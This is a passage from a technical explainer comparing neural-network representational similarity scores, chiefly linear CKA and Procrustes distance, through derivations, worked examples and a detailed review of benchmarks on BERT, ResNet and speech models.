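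Too few inputs inflate both scores, by amounts that depend on a layer's width. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to unrelated random tables with between 10 and 250,000 columns. An approximation they quote gives an uncorrected CKA of about 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest. Random matrix theory gives an NBS of about 0.10 and 0.85 for the same tables. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, explain that with many dimensions and few inputs, the best rotation fits chance coincidences, so the Procrustes distance comes out too small. Corrected CKA stayed near 0 at every width in Murphy and colleagues' test. The nuclear norm is harder to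 correct, and the estimator that Pospisil and colleagues propose lowers the bias but increases the variance. A ranking by corrected CKA can therefore differ from one by uncorrected Procrustes just because some candidates are wider. By contrast, *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* shows that recording only a few neurons makes CKA too low.

### Recurrent networks and monkey recordings

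These disagreements have come up when researchers compared models with brains. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward, on simplified versions of the two tasks in which monkeys judged either the color or the motion of moving dots. They used three architectures: an LSTM, which uses gates to control its memory, and two continuous-time networks that differ in where they apply the nonlinearity. They also varied the nonlinearity, using ReLU, tanh and a rectified tanh. They scored each network against the neural recording from the same task, which came from prefrontal cortex for one task and the frontal eye field for the other.

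The similarity measures ranked the networks differently and also led to different conclusions about whether the networks were good. Cloos and colleagues judged this by two baselines computed from the recordings. The first is the similarity between separate groups of the recorded neurons, so a network that matches this score is as similar to the recording as other neurons from the same area are. The second is the similarity between the original recording and a version averaged over all experimental conditions, which keeps only each neuron's average time course. Most networks scored above these baselines on some measures but not on others.

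The condition-averaged baseline resembles candidate B. It contains no information about color, motion or choice, but it keeps the activity common to all conditions. If that shared activity dominates the variance, the baseline will have a high CKA, and a network that encodes the task variables but has a different time course can score lower. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The comparison also included regression scores, and Cloos and colleagues give no rank correlation between CKA and Procrustes. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of measure matters, but not how much of the disagreement is between these two.

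### Twenty-seven speech representations

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech with an acoustic description of vowels. The description locates each vowel by its first two formants, the lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which depend on the position of the tongue. It comes from standard signal processing, so it doesn't depend on any of the models. The 27 representations came from 8 pretrained speech and audio models, 4 neural codecs (networks that compress sound), 4 sets of hand-designed acoustic features, 9 untrained networks and an image model run at two frame rates. In each of 15 languages, each row of a representation matrix stood for one vowel category, averaged over many recordings.

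CKA and Procrustes distance mostly agreed. The rank correlation between their orders was 0.944 over all 27 representations, where 1 means identical orders. But much of this agreement came from the easy distinction between trained models and controls such as untrained networks. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the correlation fell to 0.779, with a bootstrap interval (95% or similar) from 0.609 to 0.918.

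A Spearman correlation of that size means that the two scores order roughly one pair of models in five differently. A codec and a model pretrained on music ranked higher under CKA than under Procrustes, and an encoder trained on transcriptions ranked lower.

The two scores agreed more about groups of models than about the order within each group. Under both scores, pretrained models were closer to the vowel plane than spectral features were. The gap was 0.029 for CKA and 0.012 for Procrustes, or 8.7% and 6.7% of the difference between an untrained network's score and a perfect one.

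These figures may understate how much CKA disagrees with the full Procrustes distance. Khaous and Wisniewski reduced the representations to two dimensions before aligning them, although the nuclear norm formula makes this step unnecessary. The reduction discards a model's weaker directions, which CKA already gives little weight.

The choice of inputs can change a ranking as much as the choice of score. For English, Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew subsets of the 28 vowel categories and ranked the 16 models on each, using representational similarity analysis, which correlates two tables of pairwise distances. Rankings from two draws of 14 categories had a correlation of 0.838, slightly more than the 0.785 between CKA and Procrustes on the full English set. With only five categories per draw, the correlation was 0.313. If two scores order a pair of models differently on a few categories,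 that is weak evidence of a real difference between the scores, because a different few categories might reverse the order under one score alone.

### Does a hard task remove the disagreement?

Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice of measure matters little for networks that solve sufficiently hard tasks with no spare capacity. They prove that if a linear map plus an offset relates two such networks at adjacent layers, the individual neurons used for the task must also match. In ReLU networks, however, matching neurons can still differ by a scaling factor, which can vary from neuron to neuron.

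Such factors are enough to bring back the reversal. If the five directions of A are treated as five neurons, C is A with the first neuron's activity halved. If B keeps its four weak neurons at a tenth of their original activity instead of losing them, its CKA with A is 0.971 and its NBS is 0.855, so it still scores higher than C on CKA and lower on NBS. Every neuron in B and C now matches one in A up to a positive factor, which a ReLU network can compensate for by adjusting the weights of the next layer. For networks with the smooth softplus nonlinearity, the theorem fixes the factors at 1, which rules this example out.

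## What each score says about linear readouts

Whether B or C is the better substitute for A depends on what a later stage reads from the activations. The simplest such stage is a linear readout, or decoder. It is a single unit that sums the activations with weights *w* to produce the signal X*w* across the inputs. Harvey and colleagues (2024) compared the best readouts from two layers. Averaging this comparison over many tasks gives linear CKA, and Procrustes distance limits how far apart the readouts can be.

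### CKA as an average over random tasks

A decoding task is a target *z*, a list of *n* numbers giving the desired output for each input. The decoder's weights maximize

$$\frac1n\,z^\top Xw-\frac12\,w^\top Gw,\qquad G=aC+bI$$

where C = XᵀX/*n* is the covariance matrix of the neurons. The first term rewards a signal that varies with the target, and the second is a penalty. Its *a* part penalizes activity in the readout unit, and its *b* part penalizes large weights. In a brain, these would be the energy cost of firing and the cost of maintaining strong synapses. Setting the gradient to zero gives *w** = G⁻¹Xᵀ*z*/*n*.

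Now let *a* be 0, so that only the size of the weights matters. Each neuron's weight is then its covariance with the target, up to a constant, and the decoded signal is X*w** = K*z*/(*nb*). The kernel matrix therefore turns a target into the signal that the readout delivers. If *v** denotes the weights for Y, the inner product of the two decoded signals is proportional to *z*ᵀKL*z*. Harvey and colleagues average it over random targets whose entries have variance 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs, so E[*zz*ᵀ] = I. The average is tr(KL) times a constant, and normalizing it gives

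$$\frac{\mathbb E\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert Xw^*\rVert^2\;\mathbb E\lVert Yv^*\rVert^2}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\lVert K\rVert_F\lVert L\rVert_F}=\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)$$

For the rectangle and the square, it is enough to average over four targets, (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), because drawing one of them at random satisfies E[*zz*ᵀ] = I. Leaving out the constant factor, the rectangle's readout returns the first target multiplied by 16 and the second multiplied by 4, while the square's readout returns both multiplied by 16. Both readouts return zero for the other two targets. The inner products between the two readouts' outputs are 1,024, 256, 0 and 0, and their average is 320, the numerator of CKA. The nonzero outputs point in the same direction for both shapes, but CKA is only 0.857 because the rectangle's readout multiplies the second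 target by a smaller number than the first, while the square's multiplies both by the same number.

### Other penalties

Changing *a* and *b* produces other scores. The last column of the table gives the factor by which a readout multiplies the part of the target along a component with variance *c*.

| Score | *a* | *b* | Factor for a component of variance *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0 | any positive number | *c*/*b* |
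| GULP distance | 1 | λ | *c*/(*c* + λ) |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With *a* = 1 and *b* = λ, the decoder is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) scales each layer to a total variance of 1, then builds a distance from the gap between two layers' ridge predictions. When λ is much larger than every variance, *c*/(*c* + λ) is close to *c*/λ, so the CKA decoder is ridge regression with an extremely strong penalty.

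The GULP distance can agree with either Procrustes distance or CKA, depending on λ. For λ = 0.1, the squared GULP distances from A are 0.83 for B and 0.13 for C, so C is closer, as it is under Procrustes. For λ = 1, they are 0.034 and 0.040, so B is closer, as it is under CKA. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found a similar agreement with Procrustes distance in 37 networks pretrained on the image dataset ImageNet, where the two distances had a nearly linear relationship at intermediate λ. They call this surprising because the formulas have no simple connection. A likely reason is that *c*/(*c* + λ) compresses large variances much as a square root does, and Procrustes distance compares square roots of variances when two kernels commute.

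### The bound from Procrustes distance

For any penalty G, the decoded signal is M_X *z*, where M_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/*n*. Averaged over uncorrelated targets, the squared distance between the two decoded signals is

$$D^2=\mathbb E\lVert Xw^*-Yv^*\rVert^2=\lVert M_X-M_Y\rVert_F^2$$

Let α and β be the traces of M_X and M_Y, and let R_Δ again be the participation ratio of their difference. Let P be the Procrustes distance between XG^(−½)/√*n* and the matching matrix for Y. The theorem is

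$$\frac{P^4}{R_\Delta}\;\le\;D^2\;\le\;\frac{2(\alpha+\beta)P^2-P^4}{R_\Delta}$$

If *a* is 0 and *b* is the layer's total variance, both traces are 1 and P is the normalized Procrustes distance d̂. The earlier bound on CKA used this case. If *a* is positive, as in GULP, the theorem uses activations partly whitened by G, so it doesn't bound GULP in terms of the ordinary Procrustes distance.

Both halves of the proof use the nuclear norm of M_X − M_Y, which equals √R_Δ · D by the definition of R_Δ. The left half again uses the Powers–Størmer inequality, which bounds P² above by this norm. So P² ≤ √R_Δ · D, and squaring both sides gives the result.

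For the right half, Uhlmann's theorem lets us choose representations whose overlap equals the fidelity 𝓕. Let *x* and *y* be these representations written as vectors, with squared lengths α and β. The matrix *xx*ᵀ − *yy*ᵀ has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, and its nuclear norm, the sum of their absolute values, is √((α + β)² − 4𝓕²). Each row and column of *xx*ᵀ and *yy*ᵀ corresponds to one input and one neuron. For each pair of inputs, adding up the entries whose row and column share a neuron turns *xx*ᵀ into M_X and *yy*ᵀ into M_Y. This operation, called a partial trace, cannot increase the nuclear norm. Hence √R_Δ · D ≤ √((α + β)² − 4𝓕²), and substituting P² = α + β − 2𝓕 gives the upper bound.

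### Similar readouts and weak readouts

As with the kernels earlier, a small Procrustes distance implies a small average distance between readouts, but a small average distance implies a small Procrustes distance only if R_Δ is also small. Four pairs of layers illustrate this. Each layer has a trace of 1, so its average squared readout is 1 divided by its participation ratio.

| Pair | Average squared readout, X and Y | D² | R_Δ | CKA | d̂ |
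|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle and square | 0.68, 0.50 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.857 | 0.320 |
| Half the variance shared, half spread over 100 separate directions each | 0.2525, 0.2525 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 100 equal directions each, none shared | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 200 | 0 | 1.414 |
| One direction with 10% of the variance deleted, 10,000 equal ones kept | 0.0101, 0.0001 | 0.010 | 4 | 0.090 | 0.320 |

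In the second pair, the two layers give nearly the same readouts on average, since D² is only 2% of the squared size of either readout. But their Procrustes distance is 1, out of a maximum of 1.414, because half of each layer's variance has no counterpart in the other. This unmatched variance barely affects the average difference between readouts because each of its directions is so weak.

The abstract of the 2024 paper says that the converse holds for representations with a low participation ratio, but the theorem's condition applies to the difference between the representations. In this pair, each layer has fewer than 4 effective dimensions, while their difference has 200.

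The third pair has a small D² for another reason. Its layers share nothing, but both layers' readouts are so weak that the distance between them is also small. A small average distance therefore indicates similar readouts only if it is small compared with the size of the readouts.

The same caution applies to Procrustes distance's guarantee. In the last pair, d̂ is small and D² is only 0.010, but X's average squared readout is also about 0.010, so the distance between the readouts is about as large as X's readouts themselves.

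### Tasks that are not random

Uncorrelated targets are an unrealistic model of a task, because they would give two nearly identical photographs unrelated labels, whereas real labels tend to agree for similar inputs. Harvey and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the targets have any kernel matrix K_z = E[*zz*ᵀ], which makes the average inner product tr(M_X K_z M_Y). For example, one can draw targets from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions of the input that vary smoothly over a chosen length scale. As that scale shrinks to zero, the targets become uncorrelated again. Harvey and colleagues leave a full study of other target distributions to future work.

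CKA ranks B as closer to A than C is, but a different distribution of tasks can reverse that order. If the targets vary 8 times as much along each of A's four small directions as along its large one, the normalized average is 0.816 for both candidates, and at higher ratios C ranks higher. CKA's order is therefore correct for its own distribution of tasks and for similar ones.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested how well results for random labels carry over to real ones. They first gave 5,000 ImageNet images random labels, fitted a ridge regression to each of the 37 networks, and measured how much each pair of networks' predictions differed on 3,000 test images. At each penalty they tried, GULP with λ equal to the penalty had the highest rank correlation with these differences. They then replaced the random labels with people's ages in a dataset of face photographs. For two of the four regression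 penalties, GULP clearly predicted the differences better than earlier distances did. For the other two, CKA and Procrustes distance did about as well as the best GULP distance, whose λ did not always match the penalty. They ran the age experiment only once.

These results concern linear regression. In preliminary experiments, *GULP* failed to predict the gaps between networks when logistic regression, a linear classifier, replaced linear regression. Harvey and colleagues list extending their theory to classifiers as an open problem. Since most probes are classifiers, the decoding interpretation doesn't by itself establish that either score predicts probe accuracy.

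### Weak directions and single failures

CKA's penalty on weights favors high-variance directions, because a decoder needs large weights to read out a low-variance component at full strength. This preference is reasonable if noise enters after the layer or large weights are undesirable, but less so if the next layer can learn larger weights.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that there are networks that compute the same function, with an exact linear map between their layers, whose CKA tends to zero. For example, if two neurons vary independently across the inputs, with variances 100 and 1 in one layer and 1 and 100 in the other, the next layer can undo the difference by rescaling its weights, but CKA is 0.02. NBS is also low, at 0.198, so Procrustes distance also fails to reflect the linear equivalence, though to a lesser degree.

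Because CKA is an average, it can also be high even when a representation fails completely on a single task, as B does on any target along one of A's small directions.

Harvey and colleagues define a best-case and a worst-case score as the largest and smallest values of *z*ᵀM_X M_Y *z* over targets *z* of length 1. The worst-case score is of little use as defined. Centered layers return zero for a constant target, so the smallest value is never above 0, even for two identical layers. A useful version would have to restrict the targets, for instance to those that at least one of the layers can decode.

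Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest gap between predictions over all targets of limited size. But their proof moves the maximum inside an average, and the formula they compute is the Frobenius norm of M_X − M_Y. The true maximum is the largest absolute eigenvalue of that difference, which can be much smaller. The computed distance is therefore an upper bound on the gap for every such target, though often a loose one.

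Procrustes distance *d* also gives a limit for each task. If Q is the rotation that best aligns X with Y, reading Y with weights *w* and X with weights Q*w* gives two signals that differ by at most *d* · ‖*w*‖, because XQ − Y cannot stretch a vector by more than its Frobenius norm, which is *d*. The limit is weaker for components with small singular values. Reading out a component with singular value *s* as a signal of length 1 takes weights of length 1/*s*, so the limit becomes *d*/*s*.

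### A test with stitched networks

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, tested whether geometric similarity implies functional similarity across 58 trained image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured functional similarity by stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a trained linear map into the remaining layers of another. Two layers counted as functionally similar if the stitched network kept more than 95% of the second network's accuracy. They measured geometric similarity as the share of one layer's variance that a map from the other could reconstruct, with the map restricted to a rotation, a rotation with scaling, or a linear map with an offset.

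For all three kinds of map, the probability of functional similarity approached 1 as the reconstructed share approached 1. But many pairs with a low share were also functionally similar. Two networks can keep the same information about the labels and discard different details of the images.

This experiment also gives a rare direct comparison of the two scores. With an exact rotation and the best scale, the reconstructed share equals NBS². Among fully connected networks, CKA followed the share closely, with an R² of 0.937, although training made the maps only approximately orthogonal. The pairs ranged from nearly identical neighboring layers to layers with little in common, and this spread can produce a high R² even if the two scores disagree about pairs with similar scores. Almudévar and Ortega left convolutional networks out of this comparison and did not study transformers.

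## Tests of sensitivity and specificity on BERT and ResNet models

Almudévar and Ortega checked geometric similarity against what trained networks can do. Ding and colleagues had done this for several similarity scores five years earlier, and the common claim that Procrustes distance follows function more closely than CKA comes from their paper.

The choice of score could change a finding. Ding and Steinhardt (2021), in *Neural Network Representations*, a blog post about the paper, compared two transformers (the network design behind most language models) that differed only in their random starting weights. Their representations were similar when measured by CKA but somewhat different when measured by canonical correlation analysis, especially in the later layers. Researchers at the time usually defended a score by a property they wanted it to have, or by a test that seemed intuitively right.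 Ding and Steinhardt objected that any score can be made to look good with a suitable choice of test.

Their paper treats a score as a test of whether two representations are essentially the same or importantly different. It borrows two requirements from statistics. A good score must be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning it doesn't respond to other changes.

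Besides CKA and Procrustes distance, the main comparison includes projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). Canonical correlation analysis finds the pair of directions, one in each layer, along which activity correlates most strongly, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. PWCCA averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the first layer's activity. Ding and colleagues centered every representation and scaled it to unit norm, so differences in overall size do not affect the results.

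### Two intuitive tests

Networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training, make very similar predictions on ordinary test data. A specific score should therefore assign a small distance to corresponding layers of two such networks. Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. For five pairs of BERTs pretrained from different seeds, they computed the distance from each layer of one network to every layer of both, then averaged over the pairs.

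CKA separated the layers best. For two BERT networks with different seeds, it placed the seventh layer of one closer to the seventh layer of the other than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. Under Procrustes distance, a layer of the same network had to be four or five layers away, more than a third of BERT's depth, before it was farther than the other network's seventh layer. PWCCA failed because it placed the two seventh layers farther apart than either was from any other layer in its own network, so changing the seed affected the PWCCA distance more than a large change in depth did.

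To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from a BERT layer, starting with the smallest, and measured the accuracy of a linear probe. The probe was trained on SST-2 to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It was 80% accurate on the intact last layer, compared with 50% for guessing. A sensitive measure should give a large distance between the original layer and the truncated copy by the time accuracy has fallen substantially.

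A distance of 0.1 under CKA is not comparable to a distance of 0.1 under Procrustes, so each score needs its own baseline for what counts as "large." Ding and colleagues used each score's average distance between networks trained from different seeds, and called a truncation detectable once its distance from the original exceeded this baseline.

| Score | Share of components deleted at detection | Components left, of 768 | Probe accuracy at that point |
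|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

Under CKA, a copy of BERT's last layer with only 30 components left is still closer to the original, on average, than the intact last layer of another BERT, because CKA gives little weight to small components. The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that CKA fails to detect changes in all but the top 10 components, but the 97% given for the last layer leaves about 23.

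Squaring a distance or taking the arccosine of a similarity moves the curve and the baseline together, so the threshold, defined as the point where they cross, stays the same apart from a small effect of averaging. Such transformations would affect the comparison by Cloos and colleagues of a CKA of 0.9 with an angular Procrustes score of 0.9.

But the threshold depends on both sensitivity and specificity, which the tests were meant to separate. A score that puts networks from different seeds far apart has a high baseline, so only a severe truncation counts as detectable. PWCCA had a high baseline and still reached its threshold first. The percentages also describe a single layer, with no estimate of how much they would vary between networks.

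How bad CKA's result looks depends on how one interprets the probe's accuracy. The probe beat guessing by 30 points with all 768 components, and by 13 points after deletion of all but 23 (3%). The deleted components therefore clearly held information about sentiment, though far less per component than those CKA weights most.

### The scoring procedure

These tests rest on intuitions, and Ding and colleagues note that the intuitions need refinement. Two BERTs from different seeds do not always behave alike, for example, and a score that responds to a real difference between them shouldn't lose marks for it. They therefore replaced both tests with one procedure, which needs a set of representations and a function *f* that assigns each representation a number, such as the accuracy of a probe:

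1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as layer or random seed.
2. Choose a reference A, normally the representation with the highest *f*.
3. For every representation B in the set, compute the functional difference |*f*(A) − *f*(B)| and the distance between A and B.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the functional differences and the distances.

Suppose four candidates have accuracy gaps of 1, 3, 6 and 10 points from the reference, and their distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The distances put the first two candidates in the wrong order. Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks, is 0.8. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is in the opposite order, so it is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

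The procedure uses probe accuracy to determine how much a score should respond to the seed. In BERT, layer depth strongly affects probe accuracy and the seed affects it only weakly, so a score correlates well with differences in accuracy if it responds much more to depth than to seed. Where the seed does change accuracy, a score correlates better if it responds to the seed.

There is no reason to expect a correlation of 1, because a distance has to reflect every important way in which two networks differ, while *f* captures one of them. Ding and colleagues therefore look for a distance whose correlation is high across many functions, and they don't read much into any single value.

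### Four benchmarks

The first benchmark varies layer depth. Its language set has 120 representations, from the 12 layers of ten BERT base networks pretrained with different seeds. The functions include probe accuracy on SST-2 and on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For images, Ding and colleagues trained ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10. (A ResNet is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input.) The 14 layers of five such networks give 70 representations, and the probes use CIFAR-100, which has 100 object classes, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers.

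For the deletion benchmark, Ding and colleagues made 14 versions of a layer from each of the same ten BERTs by removing between 0 and 767 of the smallest components, which gave 140 representations. They repeated the calculation for each of layers 8 to 12, because the probe's accuracy was close to chance on earlier layers, and averaged the correlations.

The other benchmarks use accuracy on data unlike the training data. Researchers outside Ding's group had fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT base network on MNLI, using different seeds. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The networks do about equally well on ordinary MNLI examples but differ widely on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shortcuts. In one part of HANS, the two sentences in each pair share all their words, but the second does not follow from the first, as with "The judge thanked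 the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Accuracy on this part ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer, using activations on ordinary MNLI sentences.

The last benchmark is called a challenge set. For language, it uses 100 networks of a smaller size of BERT, BERT medium, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. The functions are accuracy on the Antonymy and Numerical stress tests, which contain difficult sentence pairs that test understanding of opposites and quantities. For images, it uses 100 ResNet-14s trained from different seeds. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 averages 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but they differ more on CIFAR-10C, which has the same images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

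The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged where there were several layers or corruptions. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the ResNets because the networks' layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

| Representations | Function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 BERTs × 12 layers | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| 10 BERTs × 12 layers | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
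| 10 BERTs × 14 truncations | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| 100 fine-tuned BERTs | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| 100 BERT mediums | Antonymy | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| 100 BERT mediums | Numerical | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| **Language average** | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| 5 ResNets × 14 layers | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| 5 ResNets × 14 layers | SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
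| 100 ResNets | CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |
| **Vision average** | | 0.303 | 0.312 | – |

The CKA figures for CIFAR-10C and the vision average differ from the 0.041 and 0.307 in the paper's summary table. That table swaps two entries in the CIFAR-10C row, CKA's Spearman correlation and Procrustes distance's Kendall correlation. The appendix, which lists all 19 corruptions, has them in the correct places.

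Procrustes distance leads clearly on component deletion and on HANS, by 0.109 and 0.089. CKA is slightly ahead on all four layer-depth tests, by 0.009 to 0.022, and on the Numerical stress test. CKA leads in five of the nine comparisons and Procrustes in four. Under Kendall's correlation, Procrustes leads six to three because it moves ahead on the ResNet layer-depth tests. Where the leader depends on the choice of rank statistic, the margin is too small to support a preference for either score.

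The language average favors Procrustes by 0.023. Leave out the deletion benchmark and the lead shrinks to 0.005.

The case for Procrustes looks better when it is compared with PWCCA as well as CKA. PWCCA ranks last of the three on layer depth and first on deletion and HANS, while CKA ranks first on layer depth and last on the other two. Procrustes ranks first or second on every language test and is within 0.02 of the leader on the first four. This is a reason to choose Procrustes if only one score can be used and the kind of change that matters is unknown, but the reason is weaker if the networks are known to differ mainly in depth.

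Kendall's correlation makes the size of these leads easier to judge. On component deletion it is 0.677 for Procrustes and 0.564 for CKA, so Procrustes orders about 84% of pairs correctly and CKA about 78%. On HANS, Procrustes orders about 70% correctly and CKA about 66%.

### Where the lead on component deletion comes from

If the reference is an intact layer, its CKA and its NBS with a truncated copy both fall with every deletion, so CKA and Procrustes distance rank the 14 versions of a single network in the same order. The difference between 0.860 and 0.751 must therefore involve the other nine networks.

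The detection thresholds partly explain this. For the last layer, CKA places a truncated version closer to the reference than an average intact layer from another seed if fewer than 97% of its components are deleted, which is true of nine of the reference network's 13 truncated versions. Some of these nine are much less accurate than the reference, while an intact layer from another seed is nearly as accurate, so CKA orders these pairs wrongly. Procrustes distance does the same for about seven versions.

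That accounts for only a few of the 140 representations. The rest of the gap probably arises among the 126 that belong to other networks. Deleting small components from another network's layer hardly changes its CKA with the reference until few components are left. Most of those distances would then depend more on the seed, which is only weakly related to accuracy, than on the amount of truncation, which is strongly related to it.

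Procrustes distance had a higher correlation than CKA at every layer tested, but the gap varied. At layer 10 the correlations were 0.873 for Procrustes and 0.818 for CKA, and at layer 12 they were 0.932 and 0.766.

### HANS, layer by layer

The HANS results change greatly with depth, which the average does not show. The table also includes the plain mean of the canonical correlations, which Ding and colleagues report in their appendix, and the 95% interval for the difference between Procrustes distance's correlation and CKA's.

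| Layer | Mean CCA | PWCCA | Procrustes | CKA | Procrustes minus CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.388 | 0.405 | 0.425 | 0.361 | −0.01 to 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.641 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.653 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.658 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.662 | 0.641 | 0.589 | 0.419 | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.609 | 0.574 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

In the middle of the network all the scores do about equally well, with CKA marginally ahead. Their performance differs more in the upper layers. At layer 12 they rank by how much weight they give to small components, from mean CCA, which weights every canonical direction equally, down to CKA.

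This fits the idea that the differences relevant to HANS lie in small components there. Fine-tuning on MNLI, which has three possible answers, probably leaves the last layers with a few dominant directions that separate those answers. These directions should be similar across all 100 networks, since the networks are about equally accurate on ordinary MNLI questions. The features that distinguish a network that relies on shared words from one that doesn't would then have little variance on ordinary sentences. Ding and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they suggest that CKA may follow accuracy on unfamiliar data poorly because it is insensitive to moderate differences in small singular values.

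One of the paper's more surprising results is that any of the scores predict HANS accuracy. The scores were computed from activations on MNLI sentences, so they detected differences in behavior on unfamiliar data without using any such data. Some of their response to the random seed therefore tracks real differences between networks, whereas the intuitive specificity test counted all of it as a fault.

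The intervals come from a bootstrap test. Ding and colleagues drew 100 networks with replacement from the original 100, used the most accurate network in the sample as the reference, recomputed the correlations, and recorded the differences between scores. They repeated this 2,000 times. They called a difference statistically significant if the middle 95% of its bootstrap values excluded zero.

The body of the paper reports that the differences between all pairs of scores were significant at most layers, and concludes that PWCCA beats Procrustes distance, which beats CKA. The appendix supports this for the deeper layers. For Procrustes against CKA, the interval excludes zero at five of the twelve layers (8 to 12).

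The researchers ran no bootstrap test on the layer-depth and deletion benchmarks. The bootstrap assumes that the items drawn are independent, and 12 layers or 14 truncations of the same BERT are not. The HANS networks share a pretrained starting point, but each has its own fine-tuning seed. The researchers could have resampled whole networks for the layer-depth and deletion benchmarks, but with ten BERTs and five ResNets the intervals would have been rough. CKA's lead of about 0.015 on the BERT layer tests therefore has no error bar, and neither does Procrustes's lead of 0.109 on deletion, although that lead is consistent across five layers.

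### The challenge sets

No score correlates strongly with accuracy on Antonymy, Numerical or CIFAR-10C. The Antonymy correlations are between 0.20 and 0.24. At most layers the *p*-values for Procrustes distance on that test are below 0.01, but they assume 100 independent networks, and the 100 BERT mediums come from only ten pretraining runs. On the Numerical test, the correlations at most layers are not significant even under that generous assumption. CKA's lead on that test comes mostly from layers 5 to 7, where its correlation reaches 0.26.

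Correlations near zero are also slightly inflated if the code follows the printed procedure, which compares the reference with every representation in the set, including itself. The reference has an accuracy gap of 0 and a distance of 0 from itself, so it ranks first on both lists whatever the score. In a set of 100, this would raise a true correlation of 0 to about 0.03. For comparison, the CIFAR-10C averages are 0.060 and 0.057.

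For single corruptions, the correlations with Procrustes distance range from −0.225 for changes in contrast to 0.171 for one type of noise. For contrast, networks farther from the most robust one tended to be closer to it in accuracy. CKA's correlation for contrast also has the wrong sign, at −0.145.

Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. Accuracy varies less in these sets than it does on HANS, and it may be harder for a score to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds at the same time. They published the sets so that others could try to do better. CIFAR-10C accounts for 26,600 of the paper's 30,480 examples, so the benchmark's size is a poor guide to how firmly it separates Procrustes distance from CKA.

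### The most accurate model as reference

When the reference *A* is the most accurate representation, *f*(A) − *f*(B) is never negative, so ranking the candidates by functional difference is the same as ranking them by accuracy. The benchmarks therefore test whether a representation's distance from the most accurate one predicts how much less accurate it is.

Ding and colleagues explain in a footnote why they measure distances from the most accurate model. A model with low accuracy may sit at the edge of the space of models, far from the accurate ones and even farther from other inaccurate models that make different mistakes, so distance from it might not grow with the accuracy gap. This reasoning is sensible, but it also means that the relationship between distance and accuracy depends on the reference model. A hundred networks form 4,950 pairs, and the procedure uses the 99 that include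 the best one. The blog post is less exact and describes the test as covering each pair of the 100 BERTs.

The footnote's argument also fits accuracy on HANS less well than it fits some other functions. On the part of HANS in question, the right answer is always that the second sentence does not follow from the first, so any two networks with 0% accuracy give the same wrong answer every time. The inaccurate models may therefore form a cluster of their own, and a reference taken from that cluster might have worked just as well.

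The bootstrap for HANS gives a partial check on the choice of reference network. A resample includes the most accurate network about 63% of the time, and otherwise the most accurate network drawn becomes the reference. The intervals therefore allow for some uncertainty about the reference, but only among the top few networks. There is no such check for the other benchmarks.

### Accuracy as a stand-in for function

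Ding and Steinhardt justify using accuracy by arguing that if two models differ in accuracy, they must process the data differently, so their representations must differ and a good score should reflect that difference. The converse does not hold, because models with equal accuracy can process the data very differently.

Suppose a reference probe is right on 80% of sentences and two candidates are each right on 75%. One candidate makes all the reference's mistakes plus a few more, so it disagrees with the reference on 5% of sentences. The other is wrong only where the reference is right, so it disagrees on 45% (its own 25% of errors plus the reference's 20%). Both have a functional difference of 5 points from the reference. A score that places the second candidate much farther away is correct, but the procedure doesn't rate it higher for this, and can even rate it lower if the ranks of other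 candidates shift as a result.

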